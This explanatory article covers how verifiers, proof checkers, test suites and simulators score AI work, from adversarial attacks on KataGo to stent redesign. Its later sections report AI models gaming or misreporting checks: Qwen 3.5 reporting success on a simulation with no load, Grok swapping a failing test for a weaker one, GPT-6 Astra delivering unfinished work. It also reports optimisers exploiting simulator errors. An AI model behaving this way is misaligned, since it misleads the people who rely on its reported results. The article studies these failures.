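| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

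The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of its games when the program had 4,096 visits. Defending against a known attack also took less computation than finding a new one, and over the nine rounds the attacker used about 18 times as much as the defender. But an attacker needs to find only one weakness, and that adversary needed less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the program it beat.

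In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones, expecting to capture one back. The recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the superko rule forbids, and KataGo loses much more than the two stones. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, Wu explains that this rule almost never affects which move is right and that similar shapes are usually harmless. The network's predictions for these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. Since the mistake shows up within two or three moves, search can correct it more easily than the cyclic one.

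Cyclic positions are harder to cover because they vary so much. The ring can be large or small, the group inside can be alive or dead, and either side may have more liberties. Wu says that self-play explores ordinary fights well but rarely produces rings, and that what the network learns from those fights does not carry over well enough to rings. An adversary usually settles on one or two flaws, so training against it fixes only those.

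Wu had earlier suspected that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, which then fails on large rings. The vision transformer also lost, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an opponent with the same strength and blind spots gives the program little reason to explore. Their experiments did not compare self-play with another training method, so this remains a hypothesis.

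KataGo switched to a transformer design in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It gives no results against cyclic attacks, and better average play did not protect earlier versions from them.

Another approach is to train against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of one program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several such methods in a fighting game. Almost all the resulting players were harder to exploit than the single-player policy the methods started from. But each one eventually lost more than half its games to a program trained specifically to beat it. Human players could also beat them fairly consistently by defending and landing well-timed low kicks.

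## Automatic checkers for proofs and programs

The scoring rule was right in every game that KataGo lost. Few tasks outside board games have a scorer that reliable, but proofs and computer programs come close because a computer can check them by a fixed procedure. Researchers call such evaluators verifiers. The two main kinds are proof checkers and test suites.

### Training on checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a problem, a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, had a language model write small programs that set puzzles and check the answers. One of these programs asks for the cost of the cheapest path from the top left of a grid to the bottom right, moving only right or down:

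```
2 7 3 1
5 1 8 4
3 6 2 9
1 4 7 2
```

Always stepping to the smaller neighbouring number gives a total of 2 + 5 + 1 + 6 + 2 + 7 + 2 = 25, which scores 0. Going straight down and then right gives 24, the minimum, and scores 1. The program finds the minimum with a standard algorithm and can generate as many new grids as needed for training. It checks only the total, so a model that chose a worse path but mistakenly added it up to 24 would also score 1.

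Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. A Sudoku may take a long time to fill in, but a short program can check the filled grid without knowing the solution in advance.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of everything it wrote in the failed ones. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO has no value network to estimate how well an unfinished answer is going.

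On long tasks, the average score against which attempts are compared needs a correction. *UI-Mate* (Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, 2026) trained a model to operate desktop software, where failed attempts often take more turns because they involve more trial and error. Suppose one attempt succeeds in 10 turns and scores 1, while another fails in 30 turns and scores 0. Each turn contributes its attempt's score minus the average. With an ordinary average of 0.5, the success contributes 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the failure 30 × (−0.5) = −15, so the failure dominates. *UI-Mate* instead weights the average by turns, which gives 10/40 = 0.25. The success then contributes 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 and the failure 30 × (−0.25) = −7.5, so the two balance.

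### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. In Lean, a statement is a type of object, and proving it means constructing an object of that type. This is a complete proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P":

```
fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The function takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that the result has the right type. If a theorem is about all whole numbers, the check covers every one of them.

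The kernel checks the proof against the statement that somebody typed, which may not be the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any attempted proof. A more dangerous mistake is to include a condition that no number can meet, because the statement then has a valid proof even though it applies to no numbers.

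Checking a statement can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully, and thinks the strongest evidence that they are correct is that the proof works. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

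Running the kernel usually takes few computing resources, but not always. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and the blog's author ran out of memory trying to check it, so Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 one bug let the kernel accept an invalid, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report, according to an account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's September 2026 release fixed three bugs of this type that adversarial testing with AI had found.

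### How a wrong program passes its tests

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. A model submits this:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

| Year | Correct answer | Program's answer | In the test suite? |
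|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Leap | Leap | Yes |
| 2000 | Leap | Leap | Yes |
| 2023 | Not leap | Not leap | Yes |
| 2024 | Leap | Leap | Yes |
| 1900 | Not leap | Leap | No |

The program passes all four tests and earns the full reward, although it ignores the rule about centuries. Even the test for 2000 doesn't catch the error, because 2000 is a leap year with or without that rule.

The program is wrong for three years in every 400. The formula Aguilar Martín used for rare game rules gives a suite of 100 randomly chosen years about a 47% chance of missing all the errors, and a suite of 500 about a 2% chance. It is better to test cases where a mistake is likely to show.

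A proof checker could verify a leap-year program for every year, but someone would first have to write the leap-year rule in Lean and could make a mistake in it. Programmers have proved some important programs correct, including the CompCert C compiler. These proofs have usually taken experts a great deal of work, so most software relies on tests.

### The minimum for a usable task

Tencent's team requires every training task to satisfy

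R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

where R is the verifier, E₀ is the starting state and E* is a finished state that the task's creator knows how to reach. If the first condition fails, a model can earn the reward by doing nothing. If the second fails, either the task is impossible or the verifier rejects a good solution.

The leap-year suite meets both conditions. An empty function scores 0 and a correct one scores 1, yet the suite still accepts the wrong program. The team therefore adds two kinds of probe:

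- A plausible but wrong solution, which the verifier should reject. The program above would show that the leap-year suite is too lax.
- A correct solution that differs from the reference, which the verifier should accept. A function that asks a calendar library whether 29 February exists would be one. If the suite rejected it, the suite would be too strict.

They also don't show the model that writes the verifier how the reference solution was produced, so that the verifier checks the result and not the method. The verifier and the reference solution could still rest on the same misunderstanding of the instruction, so the team runs the probes separately and also looks for problems in real attempts.

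### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is the closest successor to AlphaZero in mathematics. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, kept most of AlphaZero's design and put Lean in the place of the game engine:

| Part | AlphaZero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Board | Known facts and goals still to prove |
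| Move | Legal move | Tactic, a short command that advances the proof |
| Simulator | Rules of the game | Lean, which runs the tactic |
| Policy | Probabilities for legal moves | Suggested tactics, written as text |
| Position evaluator | Predicts the result | Predicts how many steps remain |
| Outcome scorer | Rules of the game | Lean's kernel |
| Starting point | The usual opening position | One of about 80 million statements |

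Lean has no function that lists every legal tactic, because a tactic can be almost any piece of text. AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network therefore proposes a limited number of tactics, and the search tries more at points that look important. Lean reports immediately whether each one works.

Each tactic subtracts one point, so the value of a position is minus the number of steps left. When a tactic splits a goal into several that all need proofs, AlphaProof counts only the longest branch. If one tactic leaves two goals that need 3 and 5 more steps, the value before the split is −(1 + 5) = −6. If they needed 4 steps each, the value would be −5, which steers the search toward even splits. This is similar to minimax, with the hardest remaining goal taking the place of the opponent's best reply.

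But AlphaProof has no opponent, so self-play can't supply problems of suitable difficulty. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations may have been inaccurate, but this mattered little in training because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and even a false or mistranslated one provided practice with an exact result. AlphaProof still needed human examples to start, and learned from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs before reinforcement learning began.

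For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates simpler or more general variants of the problem and trains on those before trying again. This took far more computation than search and solved many more problems:

| Computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
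| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The first set leaves out geometry, and the Putnam is an American competition for undergraduates. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking two to three days on each. Another DeepMind program solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, another language model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

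### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

By late 2026, AI systems had gone well beyond competition problems. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 research problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT's Pro mode.

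About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them, and Xena confirms that none of the three had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

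A full Lean proof of the main theorem would have exposed the mistake, because the kernel would have rejected the faulty step. But the withdrawals are weak evidence of how often papers with and without code are wrong. They come from a single error, and since about 55% of the papers had no code, the error was more likely than not to occur in that group by chance.

A paper's Lean code may also leave its main claim unchecked. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that did not state the main result, and OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from the paper. For the other theorems, a reader has to compare the Lean statement with the one in the paper and then compile the code. As of November, nobody had done this systematically, though the blog's author saw no reason to expect failures.

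*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as "remarkably good" at proving theorems, both in Lean and in ordinary prose. The paper supports a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but raises the concern that doing it as fast as possible would cause lasting damage.

### AlphaEvolve

A proof is either valid or not, but programs can also be better or worse than one another. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, uses such scores to improve programs without training a network:

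1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that returns one or more numbers.
2. The driver code picks an earlier program from a database and puts it in a prompt, along with other successful programs and their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program, and the driver code adds promising versions to the database.

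AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (grids of numbers) that needs 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it at two levels gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4-by-4 case.

The programs it evolved searched for such methods. The evaluator ran each program from many random starting points and recorded the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. That frequency gave the system something to improve before any program beat the record. A correct method must satisfy 4,096 equations, one for each entry of a 16-by-16-by-16 array. A computer can check all of them exactly, so this evaluator leaves no cases untested.

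### Using the original as the test

An existing program can also serve as the test for a copy. In 2026, hobbyists used AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the compiled programs, work that used to take volunteers years for a single game. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, 2026) explains that the work suits AI agents because a computer can check the result against the original.

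In the strictest version, the agent writes source code, compiles it and compares the resulting machine code with the game's. If every instruction matches, the copy will behave exactly like the original, bugs included. The agent can work on one function at a time, and the proportion of matching instructions serves as a score for unfinished work. A high score can still be misleading if matching the last few instructions requires restructuring the source code.

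Requiring identical machine code is stricter than necessary, because a function can do the same thing with different instructions. A looser check runs both programs on the same inputs and compares what they do. The original's behavior is the right answer for any input, so nobody has to write the answers by hand. However, the check covers only the inputs tested.

Neither check recovers everything in the original source. Compilers usually discard comments and variable names, so code that matches perfectly can still be hard to understand.

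### Models that set their own tasks

AlphaProof needed a million human-written problems to start. In another approach, one model sets the tasks, another solves them, and a verifier scores the answers. This resembles self-play because the tasks can become harder as the solver improves.

He and colleagues used a fixed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to set the tasks. It wrote about eight puzzle generators for each of roughly 100 topics, and 418 passed checks for unclear questions, loopholes and unsuitable difficulty. After training on the puzzles, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 65.9% to 75.2% on the BIG-Bench Hard reasoning tests, a relative gain of 14%. The gain was only 4% when they trained on answers written by the larger model, with no verifying code.

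In Absolute Zero (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both sets and solves problems. To set a problem, it writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program on that input to get the output. To solve one, the model sees two of the three (program, input and output) and has to supply the third. If the input is missing, any input that produces the right output counts as correct.

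If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the setter's reward is

1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1
0, if s is exactly 0 or 1

The setter receives a reward of 0.875 for a task that the model solves once in eight tries and nothing for one it never solves, which encourages tasks that the model can only just solve. This training used no human-written problems and raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4.

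R-Zero (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried a similar method on mathematics questions in ordinary language, without a verifier. The solver answered each question several times, and the majority answer was treated as correct for training. Scores rose at first. But as the setter wrote harder questions, the share of majority answers that were right fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. In longer runs, the models eventually got worse.

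By the third round, more than a third of the answers used for training were wrong. A wrong majority answer is usually a mistake the model tends to make, so training on it makes the mistake more common. A Go scorer that always counts certain dead groups as alive would reinforce errors in the same way.

### Why tree search over words is harder

Absolute Zero and R-Zero train on complete answers and do not use tree search. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried tree search while developing its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, hoping to repeat AlphaZero's loop of search and training. Its January 2025 report describes the attempt. The model divided its answers into steps, a value model scored the partial answers, and Monte Carlo tree search chose which ones to continue.

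The developers ran into two problems. First, a language model builds its text from words and fragments called tokens, and it can choose each one from more than 100,000, while a typical position in Go has about 250 legal moves. The developers limited how many continuations the search could try at each point, but it then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. Second, they found it difficult to train a value model that could judge partial answers, and its errors affected every step of the search. Search with a fixed value model could improve answers, but they could not get the training loop to keep improving the model.

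Mathematics problems have exact final answers, so DeepSeek had a good outcome scorer, but it lacked a good position evaluator. An unfinished argument is hard to value partly because a model that begins badly can notice its mistake and start again, whereas a Go player cannot take back a move.

DeepSeek instead trained on complete answers and checked only the final result and the format. During training, an early version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition. Models trained this way often backtrack and check their own work, so they do some searching within a single answer.

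Search works better when each step is larger and something can check it. AlphaProof searches over tactics, and Lean rejects any that don't work. In rStar-Math, which Guan, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft published in January 2025, every step includes Python code, and the search keeps only steps whose code runs. Four rounds of search and training, plus search at test time, raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on a standard mathematics test from 58.8% to 90.0%. This check is much weaker than Lean's because code that runs can still contain bad reasoning.

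Later in 2025, DeepSearch (Wu, Xuan and colleagues) used tree search during training with verifiable rewards. Its 1.5-billion-weight model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics tests, slightly above the best earlier model of that size, and used 5.7 times less computing time than training for longer. These results show that DeepSeek's difficulties were not a general barrier, although both systems used small models and problems with short, checkable answers.

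### What passing the tests leaves out

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of whether AI could fix real software. It contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects, screened in 2024 by software developers OpenAI hired. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and hidden tests check its fix. Some of these tests fail on the original code and pass once the human fix is in place, so each task meets Tencent's minimum requirement.

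In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. It had also audited 138 problems that its models often failed, and found that 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected working solutions. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that models found hard, but those 82 problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

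Better tests would fix unfair rejections, but working code can still be unacceptable. A leap-year function could list all 582 leap years from year 1 to 2400 and be right about every year in that range. A project's maintainer would almost certainly refuse it, since one line of code can do the same job and also works for years after 2400.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

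## Simulators as evaluators of engineering designs

A test suite can run the program an AI model has written, but engineers can't test a part that hasn't been made yet, so they test a computer model of it. The usual technique, finite element analysis, divides the part into thousands of small blocks called elements and calculates how far each one stretches under load. It gives an answer for almost any shape, but the answer describes the computer model, and the real part may behave differently.

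### From a drawing to a physical test

Consider an aluminium bracket with a flat arm that sticks out 100 mm from a wall and carries 1,000 newtons (the weight of about 100 kilograms) at its tip. The arm is 40 mm wide and 10 mm thick. The highest bending stress in such an arm is

σ = 6FL / (wt²)

where F is the load, L is the arm's length, w is its width and t is its thickness. Here the stress is 150 megapascals (MPa). If the aluminium starts to bend permanently at 270 MPa, the safety factor is 270/150 = 1.8. Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-in-the-Loop*, ask for a safety factor between 2 and 5, because a weaker part may fail and a stronger one wastes material. Making the arm 12 mm thick lowers the stress to 104 MPa and raises the safety factor to 2.6, but adds 20% to the arm's weight.

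The formula ignores the bolt holes and the corner where the arm meets its base, so an engineer would check the full shape with finite elements. The check has several layers:

| Layer | What it establishes | What it can miss | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | The computer-aided design (CAD) file describes one closed solid | A valid solid may leave no room for a spanner | The CAD software |
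| Mesh | The solid divides into elements | Stress peaks smaller than an element | The engineer, who picks the element size |
| Loads, supports and material | What pushes on the part, what holds it and how the metal responds | A gust of wind, a loose bolt or a flaw in the metal | The engineer, using measurements and building codes |
| Solver | The stresses that follow from the layers above | Anything left out of the equations, such as cracking | The software's developers and the engineer who picks the equations |
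| Objective and limits | A score, and whether the design is acceptable | Requirements that nobody wrote down | The engineer and the client |
| Manufacture | Whether a workshop can make the part | Differences between one copy and the next | The manufacturer |
| Physical test | How a real copy behaves | Years of wear, and loads outside the test | The test engineer or a regulator |

An error in an early layer carries through to the score. If vibration doubled the real load to 2,000 newtons, the 12 mm arm's safety factor would be 1.3, even though the solver's calculation was correct. The mesh can also distort the score. In the usual elastic model, the stress at a perfectly sharp inside corner is infinite, so the computed stress there keeps rising as the mesh gets finer. Real corners are slightly rounded, so the engineer has to model the rounding or leave the corner out of the score.

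Berger and colleagues had language models draw parts for 20 types of loading problem and revise them using the results of the checks. For the four models, 96% to 98% of the drawing scripts ran without geometric errors, but only 76% to 88% of the shapes could be divided into a mesh. When the models received finite element results, 49 of 83 designs (59%) had a safety factor in the target range. When they received only comments on how the part looked, 6 of 27 (22%) were in that range, and most of the others were too strong.

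Designs also had to fit the space available for the part. Claude Sonnet 4.5's designs had an average safety factor of 4.96, just inside the range, but 86% of them stuck out of that space. A score based only on the safety factor would not have reflected this.

### Redesigning a magnesium stent

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test so far of a language model working with a simulator. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a stent, a small tube of zigzag metal struts that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. A surgeon threads the stent into the vessel on a balloon, then inflates the balloon to expand the stent. This stent is made of magnesium, which gradually dissolves in the body but tolerates less bending than the metals in permanent stents. Most of the strain occurs in its 60 crowns, the bends where the struts meet.

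The objective, Q, is the 90th percentile of the strains in the 60 crowns, so six crowns have a higher strain. Compared with the original, the new stent also had to hold the vessel at least as wide open, use no more metal and shorten no more as it expanded. The CAD model had about 1,650 values that GPT-6 Astra could change, from the length of the struts to small bumps on the edge of each crown. Each simulation took about two hours, and the limit was 15 simulations, including one of the original design.

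GPT-6 Astra submitted up to three designs at a time. After each round it received the strain in every crown, along with the full simulation data, which it could analyse by writing Python programs. Its first round tried three ideas:

- Longer struts lowered Q by 15% but left the vessel too narrow.
- Wider crown tips with shorter struts made Q worse.
- Adding metal to some parts of every crown and removing it from others lowered Q by 24%, although the stent shortened slightly too much.

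Later rounds refined the third idea and lengthened the struts. The best design lowered Q by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085, and met all the limits. The calls to the model cost $19.44.

Building and meshing the same design again can change Q by up to 0.003, so Starostina and colleagues ignore differences of 0.004 or less. The improvement was about 13 times that. They also ran Tosca, an industrial optimiser that reshapes a part by moving the points on the surface of its mesh in small steps:

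| Method | Change in Q | Change in the most strained element |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −32% | −32% |
| Tosca, from the original design | −10% | +5% |
| Tosca, from a simple redesign by GPT-6 Astra | −20% | −17% |

Tosca could not change the stent's proportions, such as the length of the struts, and the original design needed those changes. It did better when GPT-6 Astra had already corrected them.

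The comparison favours GPT-6 Astra in some ways. Q was the researchers' own measure, while Tosca optimised a related one, peak stress, without the limits on width and shortening. Two Tosca set-ups closer to Q did no better than the original design in the simulations they ran, but Starostina and colleagues accept that a Tosca expert might have succeeded. They also ran the finished version of their system only once, so another run could give a noticeably different result.

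The figure of 1,650 values also overstates the size of the search. Most of GPT-6 Astra's designs used only two or three crown shapes, each repeated around the stent, and 27 to 40 numbers were enough to describe them. A conventional optimiser could search that many numbers more easily, but somebody would first have to choose the shapes.

The advantage mostly disappeared on a much smaller problem, a single crown with four adjustable values. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that builds a statistical model of the score, lowered the strain by 8.6% to 15.4%, while the language models that used all their simulations lowered it by 10.1% to 22.3%.

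### Whether the model used the results

GPT-6 Astra's training data may have included a good deal about stents, so it could have produced a better design without learning anything from the simulations. Its first idea probably came from that training, since it proposed the same kind of change, though about half as large, when Starostina and colleagues left out the strain in each crown.

To test the later changes, the researchers went back to a point in the run just after a round of results and had GPT-6 Astra continue from there. They gave it the real results in two continuations. In two others, they shuffled the results between similar crowns, so the numbers looked plausible but the highest strains were in the wrong places.

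After the first round, GPT-6 Astra made 18 predictions in each condition about which crowns would be the most strained. With the real results, 12 predictions named one of the five most strained crowns. With the shuffled results, only one did, while 14 named one of the five crowns that the shuffled results showed as most strained. Near the end of the run, GPT-6 Astra aimed its changes at the most strained crowns in both continuations with real results and in neither with shuffled results.

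This is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra used the results to locate the strain. It's weaker evidence about how much the results improved the design, because the researchers did not simulate the designs from these continuations. Also, in the shuffled runs, the model changed settings shared by the whole stent instead of strengthening only the crowns indicated by the false numbers.

### Checking the stent in a more accurate model

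The two-hour simulation expands the stent from the shape in which it was cut. In practice, a manufacturer first squeezes the stent onto the balloon, which bends the crowns the other way and can damage the metal. A more accurate model, which other researchers had built, includes this step. It took 17 hours for the original stent and 39 hours for a design that GPT-6 Astra had produced in an earlier run:

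| | Original | GPT-6 Astra's earlier design |
|---|---|---|
| Stent diameter when the worst spot begins to fail | 15.2 mm | 16.1 mm |
| Damage at the worst spot, fully expanded | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Share of the metal past the damage threshold | 7.0% | 8.6% |

Damage here means the share of the metal's volume that has turned into tiny holes. This design lowered Q by 25% in the two-hour simulation, but by 14% in the more accurate one. It also spread the strain over more of the metal. However, it took about 16% more force to squeeze onto the balloon, and some crown tips touched. The two-hour simulation could not have shown either problem because it left out the squeezing.

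The check covered one design and used a different magnesium alloy from the one in the optimisation. Nobody has run the 32% design through the more accurate model, or made and tested either stent.

### Why a person still wrote the simulation

GPT-6 Astra could change the stent, but people had chosen the loads, the material, the score and the limits. Starostina and colleagues also tested what happens when language models write this setup themselves. The task was to shape a metal bar to stretch as little as possible when pulled, a problem with a known best answer.

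Five of the six models wrote a simulation that measured the right thing in 10 of their 11 sessions, and they found the best bar in nine of those 10. The weakest model, Qwen 3.5, wrote such a simulation in only one of nine sessions. In three sessions it accepted a simulation that ran but had the wrong type of material, no pulling force or no strain, and then reported success. Without a pulling force, a bar doesn't stretch, so the simulation gives it an excellent score.

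Most of the models succeeded, so this is not a strong argument that people will always have to write the set-up. The bar was also far simpler than a stent. Even a capable model, if it wrote the test for its own design, could make the test easier instead of improving the part.

### What a slow evaluator costs

AlphaGo Zero played and scored 4.9 million games in three days of training. At two hours each, 4.9 million stent simulations would take 9.8 million hours, or about 1,100 years on one machine. Ten thousand machines could finish in about six weeks, but simulation software often needs a paid licence for each run. Starostina's team shared its licences with colleagues and usually could not run even two simulations at once.

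Prior knowledge matters more when few results are available than when results are quick to obtain. *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues, 2026) compared layouts for simplified particle detectors proposed by language models with layouts from reinforcement learning, using the same simulators and scores for both. One of the simulators reused particle data from earlier simulations, so it could evaluate a layout quickly. Reinforcement learning produced the better final designs, although people still had to define the possible actions, the constraints and the reward.

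### Training on simulated parts

Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PhyCAD*, trained language models with reinforcement learning on finite element results. Each task describes a shape, the space it must fit in and a load, with upper limits on stress, movement and mass. The model writes a program that draws the part, and a checker assigns it to one of four levels:

- Level 0: the program fails to produce a valid solid.
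- Level 1: the solid has the wrong size or lacks a required feature.
- Level 2: the geometry is right, but the simulation fails or the part breaks a limit.
- Level 3: the part meets every requirement.

The model draws four parts for each task. Training makes each one more or less probable according to

A = (L − average L) + 0.25r

where L is the part's level and r, between −1 and 1, is its rank among parts at the same level. For example:

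| Part | L | L − average L | 0.25r | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program crashes | 0 | −1.75 | 0 | −1.75 |
| 50% over every limit | 2 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.00 |
| 5% over every limit | 2 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Meets every requirement | 3 | +1.25 | 0 | +1.25 |

The rank term can change the difference between two parts' scores by at most 0.5, so a part at a higher level always scores higher than one at a lower level. With a simple sum of separate scores, a very light part could make up for being too weak. Training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on a reward without levels raised the share of valid solids from 90% to 98% but lowered the share of parts that met every requirement from 21.8% to 18.8%. With the levels, that share rose to 39.5%.

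The method also worked for the four other small models that Cui and colleagues tried, and the best one met every requirement in 58% of the test tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 15.5% and Claude Opus 5 in 7.3%, but they had no training on these tasks and only one attempt, without feedback. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they could design a part with a simulator available.

Cui and colleagues had 62,670 training tasks, so one pass through them, with four parts per task, takes about 250,000 checks. If each check took two hours, one pass would take 57 years on one machine. Their checks were practical because they modelled every part as steel that springs back completely, which is far easier to calculate than the permanent bending of a stent.

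A program also generated the loads. It fixed one end of each part and applied 100,000 newtons to the other, whatever the part was for. The limits came from an existing design, with a margin of about 10%. The trained models therefore learned to satisfy this test, whose loads may be quite different from those on a real bracket.

### Training and testing machines that move

In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to build machines in BesiegeField, a test environment based on the video game Besiege. The model chooses parts such as wheels, hinges and springs and specifies how they fit together. A machine that breaks the building rules gets no reward. Otherwise, its reward is based on how far it travels or how well it throws a boulder, depending on the task.

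Training reliably improved the best machine found within a fixed number of attempts, but its effect on the average machine depended on the task. The model mostly adjusted the positions and supports of existing designs, and rarely found a new type of mechanism. Its designs also became less varied as training went on, which leaves fewer alternatives if the design that scores highest in the simulator is hard to build.

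The same research group later tested whether language models can design mechanisms that do a complete job. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 46 tasks, including designing clamps, locks, a winch and an alarm clock. The models could choose any mechanism, so the same test would not suit every design. For example, an alarm clock might need someone to wind it or to raise a weight. Each task therefore had a fixed list of things the mechanism had to do, and a separate AI agent worked out how to test them on each design.

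The number of working mechanisms depended heavily on the help the models received:

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements only | 1 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| The requirements and a simulator | 8 of 46 | 10 of 46 |
| Tests of every function, with only "pass" or "fail" returned | 0 of 46 | 8 of 46 |
| Tests of every function, with detailed results | 22 of 46 | 19 of 46 |

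When models had only the simulator, they often chose tests that were too narrow. GPT-6 Astra ran its alarm clock's timekeeping mechanism for ten simulated minutes and tested the striker separately, but never tested setting, triggering and stopping the alarm in sequence. The clock's hour wheel also overlapped the alarm lever, so the clock could not have worked. Grok replaced a failing test of a ratchet screwdriver with a shorter one that no longer checked whether the screwdriver could drive a screw.

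Testing the whole job exposed other faults. Claude Fable 5.1 designed a gripper that passed a short test, but when the gripper put an object down, the object tipped over and the next grasp missed. The measured force on that second grasp was zero, and the requirement was 10 newtons. After Fable widened the gripper's pads and the object's support, the second grasp reached 14.4 newtons.

GPT-6 Astra scored zero when given only pass-or-fail results, but this exaggerates the value of detailed feedback because the model often stopped early and delivered unfinished work. GPT-6 Astra also set up the final tests for every model's designs, including its own. The simulator can represent two gears as a fixed ratio without modelling their teeth, so it could approve gears that would jam. Zhang and colleagues printed and assembled several mechanisms but report them only as examples, without a success rate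 for real machines.

### How optimisers exploit a simulator

An optimiser keeps any change that improves the score, even if the improvement comes only from an error in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such cases by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, describes a program that evolved ways to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Some of its solutions applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the simulator recorded the force as zero and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have wrecked the aircraft.

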